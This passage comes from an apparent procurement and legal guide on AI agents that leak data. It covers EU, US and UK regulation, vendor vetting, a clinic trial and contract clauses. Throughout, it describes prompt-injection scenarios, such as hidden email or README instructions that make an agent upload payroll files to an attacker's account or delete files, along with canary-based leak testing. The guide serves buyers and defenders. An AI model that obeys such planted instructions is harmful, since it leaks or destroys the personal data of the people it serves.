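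Products that reach the market before 11 December 2027 are mostly exempt until the vendor substantially modifies them. A vendor could therefore release an agent with a known leak on 10 December 2027 and keep selling that version without breaking the launch ban. The vendor would still have to report attacks, even after it stopped supporting the product.

An agent that gains new tools every few months may soon lose the exemption, but it is unclear how much the vendor would then have to fix. The Commission's FAQs give the example of a television that gains control of smart home devices through an update, and say the maker must bring the television into compliance. Orrick reads the later guidance as not requiring an entire older product to comply. If an update creates a new way for data to leave the product, the vendor should at least expect the rules to apply to that new route.

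### The same leak in three launches

Suppose that in January 2028 a researcher publishes details of a leak in a common agent design. Hidden instructions in an email make the agent upload a payroll file to an attacker's account at an approved storage service. The agent's proxy allows the upload because it doesn't check whose account receives the file. Three vendors confirm that their unreleased products have the same leak, and all three plan to launch in the EU on 1 March.

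One vendor is launching a desktop agent that depends on the vendor's cloud service, where the proxy runs. The Act covers the desktop program and the cloud service together. The vendor knows about the leak, and an attacker can exploit it with one email, so the vendor must remove the risk before launch. The vendor could make the proxy reject other people's accounts, take the storage service off the allowlist, or launch the agent without access to confidential files. Telling customers not to connect their payroll folder wouldn't be enough, because the agent is meant to work with office files.

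If the researcher had published the leak on 2 March and the vendor hadn't already known about it, the launch would have been lawful. The rules for products already on the market would then require the vendor to fix the leak without delay. For a payroll leak that anyone can cause by email, the vendor would probably have to block uploads at once, even if the permanent repair took longer.

Another vendor is launching an agent that customers use only in a browser, with no app or extension. The Act's launch ban probably doesn't apply, although the leak could do just as much damage. The vendor still has security duties under data protection law because the payroll file contains personal data, and NIS 2 may apply if the company is large enough. If the vendor released a browser extension in June that relied on the same cloud service, the Act would cover both the extension and the service, and the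 vendor would need to close the leak before launching the extension.

The remaining vendor is launching an installed agent as a "research preview". Anyone can subscribe for €20 a month and the preview has no end date, so the vendor will struggle to show that it is supplying the software only for testing. Customers also can't tell from the label that the product breaks the Act. The vendor should therefore expect authorities to apply the launch ban as they would to the finished desktop agent.

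The preview would be more likely to qualify for the exemption if the vendor ran it for six weeks with the required notice and then ended access. The vendor would still be expected to reduce the risk as far as possible, so it would be hard to justify leaving the upload route open when a simple account check would close it.

### Compensation for damage

The Cyber Resilience Act lets authorities order corrections and impose fines. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, makes manufacturers strictly liable for damage from defective products, so people who are harmed can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

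The directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. It explicitly includes software and AI systems, whether customers install them or use them over the internet. The browser-only agent in the example would therefore be a product under this directive, even though it is probably outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

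Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer can often defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It can't use this defence if the defect results from a missing security update that was within its control and necessary to keep the product safe. According to the Commission's FAQs, which link the directive to the Cyber Resilience Act, the directive doesn't itself require a manufacturer to issue updates, but the manufacturer can be liable for harm that results from not issuing one.

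Breaking the Cyber Resilience Act could also make a claim easier to prove. A court must presume that a product is defective if it violates mandatory safety requirements meant to protect against the kind of damage the claimant suffered. The manufacturer can try to rebut that presumption.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim for their own damage, so the clerk's company can't use it to recover its losses. An employee can claim even if they never bought or used the agent. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes.

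A leak often causes none of these. Copying a payroll file leaves the original intact, and the directive distinguishes destroying data from leaking it. Financial loss or a privacy violation alone isn't enough for a claim either. An employee whose leaked salary caused only embarrassment would have no claim, but one who developed a medically recognised psychological illness might. An agent that followed a hidden instruction to delete someone's family photographs would fit the rules much better, provided the owner couldn't restore them from a free backup.

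Member states must adopt national laws implementing the directive by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, an injured person normally can't rely on the directive alone in a claim against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible. Buyers and claimants therefore need to check the relevant country's law and when it came into force. The older product liability rules continue to apply to products that reached the market before 9 December 2026.

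### Security duties for personal data and high-risk AI

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more useful to the employee whose salary leaked. It has applied since 25 May 2018 and covers personal data in installed and browser-only products. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the available technology and the cost of using it. It also calls for regular testing of security measures where appropriate.

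The GDPR places these duties on both the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor, any company that processes the data on the controller's behalf. When the clerk's company uses a hosted assistant for payroll, the company is usually the controller and the vendor is usually a processor. Neither can leave security entirely to the other.

The GDPR doesn't set a deadline for fixing software flaws. But a vendor that knows an agent can send payroll records to strangers, and has a practical fix, would struggle to argue that leaving the flaw in place was appropriate. If the agent runs entirely on the customer's computers and the vendor never handles the data, the vendor may not be a processor. The customer would then have the GDPR duty, which is one reason the Cyber Resilience Act matters for installed software.

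After a breach of personal data, a controller must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A processor must tell the controller without undue delay. The controller must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. These duties are separate from the reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, so one payroll leak could require reports to two authorities.

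People can claim compensation for financial and non-financial damage. In a December 2023 ruling on a hack of Bulgaria's tax authority, the Court of Justice held that a well-founded fear of someone misusing leaked data can count as damage. It also held that a breach doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate. A vendor's records of tests and fixes could therefore be important evidence. Violating Article 32 can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

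The GDPR covers only personal data. If an agent leaks a confidential product design that contains none, the company has to rely on other laws or its contract with the vendor.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour or output by exploiting their weaknesses. The article mentions inputs designed to make a model make mistakes, which fits prompt injection well. An assistant that summarises price lists usually isn't high-risk, but one that a vendor intends for screening job applications generally is.

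The AI Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as machinery that have their own EU safety rules. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. A high-risk product that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act can satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements by meeting that Act's requirements and documenting the necessary level of protection.

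### The United States

No general federal law requires software vendors to fix known flaws. Congress has mostly regulated security by sector. Makers of internet-connected medical devices, for example, must have plans for finding and patching vulnerabilities, and other rules protect health records and financial data. When customers sue, the software licence often limits the vendor's liability, and courts may reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

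Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against some vendors whose products leak data. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A vendor may deceive customers by making a false claim about security or leaving out something important. If a vendor advertised that its sandbox had no network access while knowing that data could leave through domain-name lookups, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive without showing that the product was unfair.

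The FTC has used these powers against companies that left software flaws unfixed. In 2013 it accused the phone maker HTC of introducing flaws that let apps record audio or send text messages without the user's permission. It also said HTC had no adequate process for handling reports from security researchers. In a settlement, HTC agreed to release patches and set up a security programme. The case is a useful precedent for agents because a trusted program on the phone gave other software access it shouldn't have had.

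In 2016 the FTC settled a case against ASUS, which had advertised its routers as protecting home networks. The FTC alleged that ASUS had been slow to fix known vulnerabilities and hadn't properly warned customers. Attackers had reached more than 12,900 storage devices connected to the routers. The settlement required ASUS to set up a security programme, undergo independent audits for 20 years and notify customers about updates.

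The FTC sued D-Link, another router maker, over its security. In 2017 a federal judge dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC hadn't identified actual harm to consumers, but allowed some of the deception claims to continue. D-Link settled in 2019 and agreed to improve its security programme. A deception claim could be harder to make against an AI vendor that truthfully disclosed a leak, and an unfairness claim could be harder to make if there were no recorded attacks. However, if an agent's leaks leave little trace, attacks may have caused harm without being recorded.

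The FTC usually acts after a problem appears, and it generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can seek an order that requires changes, then ask a court for penalties if the company breaks the order. In 2022 it warned companies to protect consumers from a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used software component, and said it would pursue those that failed to take reasonable steps. The warning didn't set a fixed deadline for every patch.

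CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency had reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received such demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

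A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't establish that a company broke the law. The inquiries could still affect how vendors handle leaks, because internal reports may show what a vendor knew, when it knew and what it told customers. State attorneys general can bring their own consumer protection cases, and every state requires organisations to notify people about certain data breaches. Those laws generally apply after a breach, so they do little to stop a vendor from releasing a product that leaks data.

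### The United Kingdom

The UK's binding product security rules are narrower than the Cyber Resilience Act. Since 29 April 2024, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has applied to consumer devices that can connect to the internet or a network, such as smart speakers and cameras. Manufacturers can't use easily guessed default passwords. They also have to explain how to report a security flaw and state how long, at minimum, they will provide security updates.

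These rules don't set a minimum length for that period or ban the sale of a device with a known exploitable flaw. They also don't cover an office assistant sold as standalone software. A smart speaker with a built-in agent would be covered, but its maker could meet the rules on passwords, reporting and update periods even if the agent still leaked data. The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the rules and can fine companies up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

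The government's Software Security Code of Practice, published in May 2025, fits agent products much better. Under the code, vendors should test their software, run a process for receiving vulnerability reports, and provide timely security updates. The code is voluntary, so a regulator can't fine a vendor merely for ignoring it, but a customer can ask whether the vendor follows it.

The UK's version of the GDPR imposes a similar legal duty to secure personal data. In March 2025 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces it, fined Advanced, a software supplier to the health service, £3.07 million after a ransomware attack. The regulator criticised the company's inadequate patching and vulnerability scanning and gaps in its login protection. Advanced was a processor, so the case shows that a vendor handling data for its customers can be fined for its own security failures.

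A British or American vendor that sells an installed agent in the EU will have to follow the Cyber Resilience Act for that product. Releasing the same fix everywhere may then be cheaper, but British and American product rules generally do not require it.

### Main duties and dates

The table gives the position in December 2026, including duties that have yet to start.

| Duty | Covered products | Trigger | Date | Enforcer |
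|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch without known exploitable vulnerabilities (Cyber Resilience Act) | Installed software and the vendor's cloud services it needs | Placing a product on the EU market or substantially modifying it | From 11 December 2027 | National market surveillance authorities |
| Handle vulnerabilities (Cyber Resilience Act) | Same products | A flaw during the support period | From 11 December 2027 | National market surveillance authorities |
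| Report exploited flaws and severe incidents (Cyber Resilience Act) | Same products, including older ones | Becoming aware of the attack or incident | Since 11 September 2026 | National market surveillance authorities |
| Compensate for damage (Product Liability Directive) | Installed and hosted software | A defect that causes a covered loss | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, through national law | Civil courts |
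| Manage security risks (NIS 2) | Cloud services from medium-sized and large providers | Providing a covered service | National laws due by October 2024 | National cybersecurity authorities |
| Protect personal data (GDPR) | Products used to process personal data | Processing the data | Since 25 May 2018 | Data protection authorities and courts |
| Resist attacks (AI Act, Article 15) | High-risk AI systems | Placing the system on the market or putting it into service | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 under the Digital Omnibus | National market surveillance authorities |
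| Avoid unfair or deceptive practices (US FTC Act) | Most commercial products and services | An unfair practice or misleading claim | In force | Federal Trade Commission |
| Meet password, reporting and update information rules (UK) | Consumer connectable devices | Supplying a device in the UK | Since 29 April 2024 | Office for Product Safety and Standards |
| Protect personal data (UK GDPR) | Products used to process personal data | Processing the data | In force | Information Commissioner's Office and courts |
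| Follow the Software Security Code of Practice (UK) | Software sold to organisations | The vendor's choice to adopt it | Published May 2025 | None; voluntary |

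## Checking a vendor before buying

Because the EU's launch ban doesn't apply until December 2027, a buyer choosing an agent now has to find out for itself how the product could leak data. This takes five steps: rank the intended use by the data it exposes, identify the suppliers behind the product, ask the vendor for evidence, run a short trial, and decide whether to buy the product, buy it with some functions disabled, or reject it.

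### Ranking the use and identifying the suppliers

The buyer should rank the use and not the vendor, because the same product can be harmless in one department and dangerous in another.

| Rank | Data the agent can reach | Checks before buying |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Public web pages, drafts meant for publication | Read the vendor's documentation and keep private accounts disconnected |
| Medium | Ordinary business email, internal documents | Question the vendor and run a trial |
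| High | Health records, payroll, passwords | Do the same, and buy only if the environment blocks every known exit for this data |

An agent's rank depends on the most sensitive thing it can read, so a scheduling assistant connected to a whole mailbox takes the rank of the most confidential message in it. Giving the assistant a separate mailbox may lower its rank and is often the cheapest protection available.

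The buyer should next check third-party risk, the risk an organisation takes on through its suppliers and their suppliers. Almost all of the 30 prominent agents documented in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) relied on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Another company may host the product, and others may supply its connectors, which link the agent to services such as a calendar. The buyer should ask which of these companies receive its data in readable form, and which can change their part of the product without telling anyone.

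Connectors need the most care. Anthropic points out that a customer can inspect a locally installed tool and stay on one version, while the maker of a hosted connector can change its behaviour at any time after the customer approves it. Checking a connector for malware also doesn't make the text it fetches safe, because a GitHub connector that passes every check can still bring a README containing malicious instructions into the agent's context.

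### Five questions for the vendor

The answers in this table are invented.

| Question | Informative answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which disclosed leaks remain open? | "One. The agent can still load images from outside addresses. You can switch images off, and we plan a fix for March." | "We have had no known breaches." |
| Which exits are on by default? | "Opening web pages and link previews. Here is the setting that turns off each one." | "Administrators have full control." |
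| Did you test the whole product or only its model? | "Both, and the product with its default settings and connectors." | "We use a leading model with excellent safety scores." |
| Who tested it, when, on which version, and with how many attempts? | "An outside firm, in October, on version 4.2. Six of 2,000 adaptive attempts leaked data." | "Independent experts test our product regularly." |
| How did you handle past reports? | "We received eleven this year and rejected four, for these reasons. Half the fixes took under 40 days." | "We run a bug bounty programme." |

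Every evasive answer here could be true. A vendor can have no known breaches even if its product lets data out freely, because many leaks leave no trace. The informative answers give the buyer something to check or a setting to change. A buyer shouldn't reject a vendor merely for admitting to an unfixed leak, since a vendor that admits to none may have more. But if the leak affects high-ranked data and has no workaround, the product is unsafe even though the vendor disclosed the problem.

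The buyer can check the first answer by searching for the product's name in the CVE catalogue and on the blogs of researchers who study agents. It should be suspicious of any claim that the product is immune to prompt injection, which OpenAI has written is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

How data can leave a product can depend on which plan the customer buys. In *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*, Borah (2026) reports that Cowork's Chrome integration was off by default only on the Enterprise plan, and that it ran outside the sandbox with the user's logged-in sessions. Borah also reports that Cowork's web search and web-fetch tools bypassed the network controls. An administrator who had restricted the network could therefore have left both routes open. Borah works for Akto, which sells security for agents, and Anthropic may have changed the settings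 since July, so a buyer should use the article as a list of things to ask about.

Borah also found that Anthropic left Cowork activity out of its audit logs, compliance interface and data exports on every plan. A buyer with regulated data should ask what records it would have after a leak.

Anthropic's results for its Chrome extension are a good example of an informative answer to the question about the product and its model. Anthropic measured attacks against the model alone, the model with the extension's original safeguards, and the model with improved ones. This comparison shows a buyer how much of the protection comes from the product. A vendor that rents its model and passes on the supplier's results has provided only the first measurement.

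The tested version matters because Anthropic, for one, upgraded Claude Fable 5.1 after only ten weeks.

### What vendors publish about their tests

The 2025 AI Agent Index is still the latest edition on the index's website, and its information stops at the end of that year. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and nothing about outside testing for 23. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card (a developer's report on its tests and safeguards) for the agent itself. Business platforms were the least open, with no public information in 66% of the safety categories, compared with 44% for chat products.

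The more autonomous agents weren't much better documented. Four of the 13 agents with "frontier levels" of autonomy had disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

The Index relies on public information, so a gap in it doesn't prove that nobody tested the product. A vendor may share results with a customer who signs a confidentiality agreement. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries. A customer about to pay has a better chance of getting an answer than the researchers did.

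The large AI companies publish much more, though mainly about their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share of successful attacks fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training, so the result may not carry over fully to unfamiliar attackers. OpenAI also had Gray Swan test the model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* warned that the previous model's figures describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

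OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests, one of them called "Connectors", because recent models had nearly perfect scores. A high score on an old test may therefore do little to distinguish a vendor's product from others. The date of a card matters too. OpenAI published this one on 3 September and revised it on three later days that month. The last revision added an appendix on dots, a range of always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra. Someone buying dots should read that appendix as well as the model's results.

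A vendor can also choose which result to quote. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 gives an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. A salesperson for a product built on Opus 5 could truthfully quote only the browser result, even if the product reads email and never uses a browser.

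Summaries can also hide bad news. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for quietly reporting weaker protection against injection under a reassuring headline, and finds similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Buyers should go straight to the detailed results, which are in section 5.2 of the GPT-6 Astra card. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, gives the same section number for Anthropic's latest card.

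### What certificates show

A buyer who asks for test results will often receive certificates, because all but five of the agents in the Index had some documented compliance standard. For its Breeze agents, for example, HubSpot lists SOC 2 among its compliance documents and names the firm that ran a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in). Staufer and colleagues found neither the method nor the results of that test.

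SOC 2 is a report by an independent auditor on how a company protects its customers' data. A Type II report covers how well the company's controls worked over a period, usually six to twelve months. It can be good evidence that the vendor restricts which employees can read stored email, keeps logs and responds to incidents. These controls matter because a vendor's employee can also leak a payroll file. But the auditor doesn't usually test whether the agent obeys instructions planted in a document.

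ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certificate shows that the vendor has a system for assigning responsibility and handling AI risks. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* notes that the standard covers processes and doesn't measure the controls on a particular agent. A certified vendor might have a manager review every address on its allowlist, and one of those addresses could still accept uploads to an attacker's account.

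AIUC-1, a newer standard specifically for agents, is more relevant because it requires adversarial testing every quarter. The buyer should still ask for the results and find out which ways of leaking data the testers tried.

In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) compared vendors' certificates with the defences of 100 agents. They found almost no correlation between the two, except for monitoring. Because they scored the defences from public evidence, this is limited evidence of how well the defences work in practice, but we would expect this result if auditors examine the company and not the agent.

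Certificates are more useful when the buyer reads the documents behind them. A full SOC 2 report describes the systems the auditor examined, the dates the audit covered, any controls that failed, and the controls the auditor assumed customers would operate. If the vendor launched its agent after the audit period, the report doesn't cover it.

### Judging outside ratings

The comparison of certificates comes from a rating that Adversa AI published in June 2026. The company's press release, *AIRQ* (2026), calls the rating independent, but all three lead authors list Adversa AI as an affiliation, and the company sells attack testing and protection for agents. The finding that only 11% of agents are both capable and well defended is good for that business. It could still be right, so the buyer has to look at the method.

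Adversa AI's *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* states that its rating is "not a penetration test or hands-on security audit". An automated AI pipeline collects public documents and uses them to score each agent, and people review the results it flags. A buyer could easily get a different impression from SecurityWeek's *Security of 100 AI Agents Tested and Ranked*.

The headline score is also easy to misread. Adversa AI calculates it as

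B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5),

where A is how exposed the agent is to attack, B is how much damage a compromised agent could do, and D is the strength of its defences. A higher score is better. When D is 7, the fraction equals 1 and the score is simply B. Of two agents with defences of 7, one that could do little damage (B = 2) scores 2, which Adversa AI labels "critical risk". One that could do great damage (B = 8) scores 8, or "minimal risk".

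Adversa AI says the score measures how much capability an organisation can adopt given the agent's defences, and that it deliberately penalises limited agents. The score may suit a company that wants the most powerful agent it can defend, but it's the wrong one for a buyer who wants to know which product would leak less. Penalising limited agents also seems to conflict with the advice of Neelou and colleagues to value a small potential for damage as much as a long list of controls.

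Published attacks also raise an agent's exposure score, so a product that researchers have studied closely can look worse than one they have ignored. Neelou and colleagues warn readers to treat a clean record as a sign that nobody has looked. They also sensibly recommend scoring a product twice, once as the vendor ships it and once as the customer will configure it. The separate scores for defences are more useful than the total, and the scoring criteria make a good list of questions for a vendor.

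A rating from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, involves more direct examination, using scans by three outside companies (Catteddu, 2026, *RiskRubric Updates*). The alliance is extending the rating from models to agents and MCP servers, so a buyer should check which of these a given score covers.

Any rating should make clear who paid for it. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026), a plan for testing AI security products, has sections on funding, vendor selection, disputes and opting out. The opt-out rules matter because if vendors can withdraw after seeing a poor result, the published ranking will contain mostly good results.

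### The trial and the decision

The trial is a small leak test, run with the same precautions as any other, on the plan and settings the buyer intends to use. Two weeks is usually enough, because the buyer is mainly checking which ways data can get out rather than measuring a very low leak rate.

If the environment blocks every known exit for high-ranked data, the organisation can buy the product as it is. If an exit is open but the trial confirms that a setting closes it, the organisation can buy the product and use that setting to disable the function. It should not buy the product if the exit stays open, or if the vendor neither answers the questions nor allows a trial. For medium-ranked data, a low leak rate may be acceptable if the agent saves enough work.

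### An email agent for a clinic

Suppose a clinic with twelve staff wants an agent to sort its email, draft replies to patients and suggest appointment times. (The vendor and all the figures are invented.) This use ranks as high risk because the clinic's mailbox contains test results and referral letters, anyone can write to it, and the agent can send email and open web pages. Before contacting a vendor, the clinic moves the results and referrals to a second mailbox that the agent won't have access to. The original mailbox still ranks as high risk because a booking can reveal an illness, but a leak would now expose much less.

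The vendor rents its model from an AI company and its servers from a cloud provider, and both receive the text of the emails. It also offers a calendar connector that a fourth company hosts. The clinic skips the connector and uses the calendar in its existing email service, so there is one fewer company that could change something without notice.

When the clinic asks for evidence, the vendor first sends the model's system card and a SOC 2 report. The card doesn't cover the vendor's tools, and the audit ended before the agent launched. The clinic repeats its five questions and gets better answers. A researcher reported a leak through image addresses in June, and the vendor fixed it in August. The agent can open any web page by default, but an administrator can switch this off. In September, the vendor's own staff attacked the whole product 500 times, and four attempts leaked data, all through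 web pages. The model has changed since then. The clinic confirms the June and August dates in the researcher's published account, which makes the vendor's other answers easier to believe.

For the trial, the clinic fills a mailbox with data on invented patients. With default settings, three of 60 poisoned emails make the agent send a canary to the logging server through a web address. The clinic then switches off outbound web access and asks the agent to open a page on the server, load an image from it and look up its domain name. The agent tries all three, and nothing reaches the server. The clinic needs to check this because a similar switch in Atlassian's Rovo left a way for data to get out.

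The agent can still leak data through outgoing email, because a hostile message could make it copy another patient's details into its reply to the attacker. The product can hold every reply as a draft until a receptionist sends it, but someone who checks 80 drafts a day may miss one bad sentence. The vendor also has a setting that lets the agent read only the conversation it is answering and the free times in the calendar. In the trial, the agent's attempts to open other patients' messages fail with this setting on, so it has no other patient's details to put in a reply.

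The clinic buys the agent with outbound web access and automatic sending switched off, and with each reply limited to its own conversation. With these settings, the agent completes 45 of 50 ordinary tasks in the trial, down from 47, mostly because it can no longer look up things like another hospital's address, which a receptionist can do instead. If switching off web access had not worked in the trial, the clinic would have refused the product, however few of the vendor's 500 attacks had succeeded. Before signing, the clinic will ask the vendor to put its answers in the contract, and it will repeat the direct requests after each update.

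## What a contract can require

The clinic's vendor gave useful answers before the sale, but the clinic needs a contract to oblige the vendor to keep the web-access switch working and to give warning before adding a new tool. The most useful terms cover things the customer can check, such as whether a request from the agent reaches an outside server, because a customer can't enforce a promise without knowing that the vendor broke it.

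Vendors will resist many of these terms in their strongest form, sometimes with good reason. The wording suggested here is a starting point for a lawyer, since courts in different countries can interpret the same words differently.

### Defining a security defect

Many software contracts define a defect as a failure to work as the documentation describes. An office assistant that emails the payroll file to a stranger might not be defective in that sense, because the documentation describes an assistant that reads files and sends email, and warns that hidden text can mislead it. The contract therefore needs its own definition:

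> A security defect is any way for someone who isn't entitled to the customer's data to obtain it through the product, including by hiding instructions in content the product reads. This applies even if the product is working as designed.

Under this definition, a defect depends on data reaching the wrong person. A model that follows a hidden instruction inside a sandbox that blocks the transfer isn't defective, so the vendor isn't promising a model nobody can fool. A fair compromise with the vendor is to exclude leaks through a tool the customer added, or through a protection the customer switched off after a written warning. An exception for "known limitations of AI" would go too far, since it could cover almost every leak through prompt injection.

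Under this definition, it also no longer matters whether a leak is a security flaw or a model safety issue. That distinction was Anthropic's first reason for closing the report on the Files API.

### Known leaks and test reports

At signing, the vendor should list every known leak it hasn't fixed, with the data at risk, how it could get out and any workaround. It should update the list at each release. The list should include reports the vendor closed without a fix, and leaks in its other products that share the same component. Without those entries, a company buying Claude Cowork on launch day could have received an empty list, because Rehberger had reported the leak in a different Claude product.

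Vendors worry that such a list could help attackers, or that a rival could pose as a customer to get it. The customer can agree to keep the list confidential. The vendor can leave out the injection text and take ten days to check each new report before adding it. Some vendors will offer to disclose only "material" leaks. The customer should define "material" by the kind of data leaked, so that any leak of payroll or health records counts.

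The vendor should also supply a test report for the version it delivers, stating the model, the settings, the exits tried (routes by which data could leave), the number of attempts and the number of leaks. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a template for public bodies, requires the supplier to test before delivery against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. If the public body asks, the supplier must also test in the public body's own environment. That second requirement is a good one for agents because their exits depend heavily on what the customer connects to them.

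A vendor that updates its product every week can't repeat thousands of attacks each time, but it can automatically check at every release whether a canary can leave through each exit. It can repeat the attacks whenever it changes the model, the tools or the default settings, and at least once a quarter.

### A schedule of deadlines

A vendor may be able to shut off the route the data leaks through within an hour, even if a proper repair can take months. If the contract sets only one deadline "to fix" a leak, the vendor can leave that route open while its engineers work on the repair. This draft therefore treats shutting off the route and repairing the leak as separate tasks.

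| Step | Deadline | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge | 2 days | Confirm that the report has arrived and name the person handling it |
| Contain | 7 days | Switch off the exit, or give the customer a setting that does so |
| Repair | 30 days if the exit is still open, 90 days if it is off | Change the product so that the feature works without the leak |
| Prove | 10 days after the repair | Repeat the attack, ask the agent directly to send a canary by the same route, and share both results |

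The first three deadlines run in calendar days from the day the vendor receives a report, whoever sent it. Closing the report doesn't stop these deadlines from running unless the vendor shows that the environment blocks the exit. Any new product or feature the vendor supplies to this customer in the meantime must already have that exit closed.

Vendors may say that a hurried repair can break other things, or that the repair depends on another company. The schedule therefore gives them 90 days once the exit is off, and the customer could agree to one 30-day extension if the exit stays off. Past repairs at OpenAI, Microsoft and Salesforce suggest that 90 days is realistic for a large vendor. Vendors may also say that some customers would rather accept the risk than lose the feature. In that case, the vendor can switch the exit off by default and let an administrator turn it back on after reading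 a description of the leak.

The Files API leak shows how much the length of a repair deadline matters. Rehberger reported the leak on 25 October 2025, and Anthropic launched Cowork with the same leak 79 days later, on 12 January 2026. A 30-day deadline would have passed on 24 November, so Anthropic would have been 49 days late at launch. A 90-day deadline would have run until 23 January, so Anthropic would have launched a new product with a known leak while still within the deadline. Anthropic hasn't published the date of the repair, so it's unclear whether it would have met the 90-day deadline. Both deadlines are hypothetical and don't describe any actual contract.

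The containment deadline would have passed on 1 November. Users could have contained the leak from the start, since Embrace The Red pointed out that they could disable the feature that let the data out. Containment would have been harder in Cowork, which needed Anthropic's address to work. This is a good reason for a contract to require the vendor to close the route data can leak through before releasing a new product.

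The date the deadlines start also matters. If they had run from the day Anthropic accepted the report as in scope, they would have started five days late, and they would never have started if Anthropic hadn't changed its mind.

### The right to test and publish

A vendor's terms of service may forbid even paying customers from attacking its product. The contract should therefore let the customer, or a tester it hires, attack the product using invented data and the customer's own accounts. To protect its service, the vendor can limit the number of requests, ask for a few days' notice and ban attempts to reach other customers' accounts.

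The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for federal agencies, secured a similar right in an AI contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the government can run its own automated benchmarks on the live product, with the same settings its staff use, and the contractor has to use "best efforts" to supply the tools for this. Zava recommends that private buyers try using such a right during the pilot, because a demonstration on a separate connection to the model wouldn't show how the actual service behaves.

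A contract could let the vendor see a draft two weeks before publication and ask the customer to remove the injection text and anything about other customers. Vendors will often ask for a veto instead, but that would let them hide a leak they had decided not to fix. The customer could publish once the leak is repaired or 90 days after the report, whichever comes first, and should always be free to inform regulators and warn the people whose data is at risk.

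### Notice of changes

A test result can become useless when the vendor replaces the model, adds a connector or switches on link previews. GSA's clause requires the contractor to give notice within seven days after identifying a material change that degrades performance or truthfulness, or weakens the model's guardrails. As Zava notes, this means the customer gets no advance warning.

The wording also misses some changes that could lead to leaks. A new email connector gives the agent another way to send data out, but the model may be as accurate and well guarded as before, so a contractor could reasonably decide that it didn't have to give notice. A private contract should specifically require notice of new tools, new ways to send data out and changed default settings.

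Vendors dislike long notice periods because customers want new features quickly and security fixes can't wait. If the vendor ships new tools switched off, the customer can test them before turning them on, and notice on the day of release is enough. Security fixes can go out without advance notice.

Replacing the model is harder, because the provider eventually retires the old one. GSA's contractors must make reasonable efforts to let agencies use the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Zava compares this with Anthropic's announcement on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, which gave developers 61 days. To leave its customers 30 days for testing, a vendor whose product ran on that model would have had 31 days to get the product working on the successor.

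### Suppliers behind the vendor

The customer can ask that every company handling its data owe the vendor the same confidentiality, incident notice and deletion that the vendor owes the customer. Many vendors can't get such promises from their model supplier. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, which discusses an early draft of the clause, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the government. The draft made the company responsible for its AI supplier's compliance, although their only agreement was a click-through contract the company couldn't negotiate.

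GSA's final version is narrower. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contractors must now pass the duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, and must use "best efforts" to vet them. If a third-party supplier retires a model, the contractor has five business days to pass on the notice it received.

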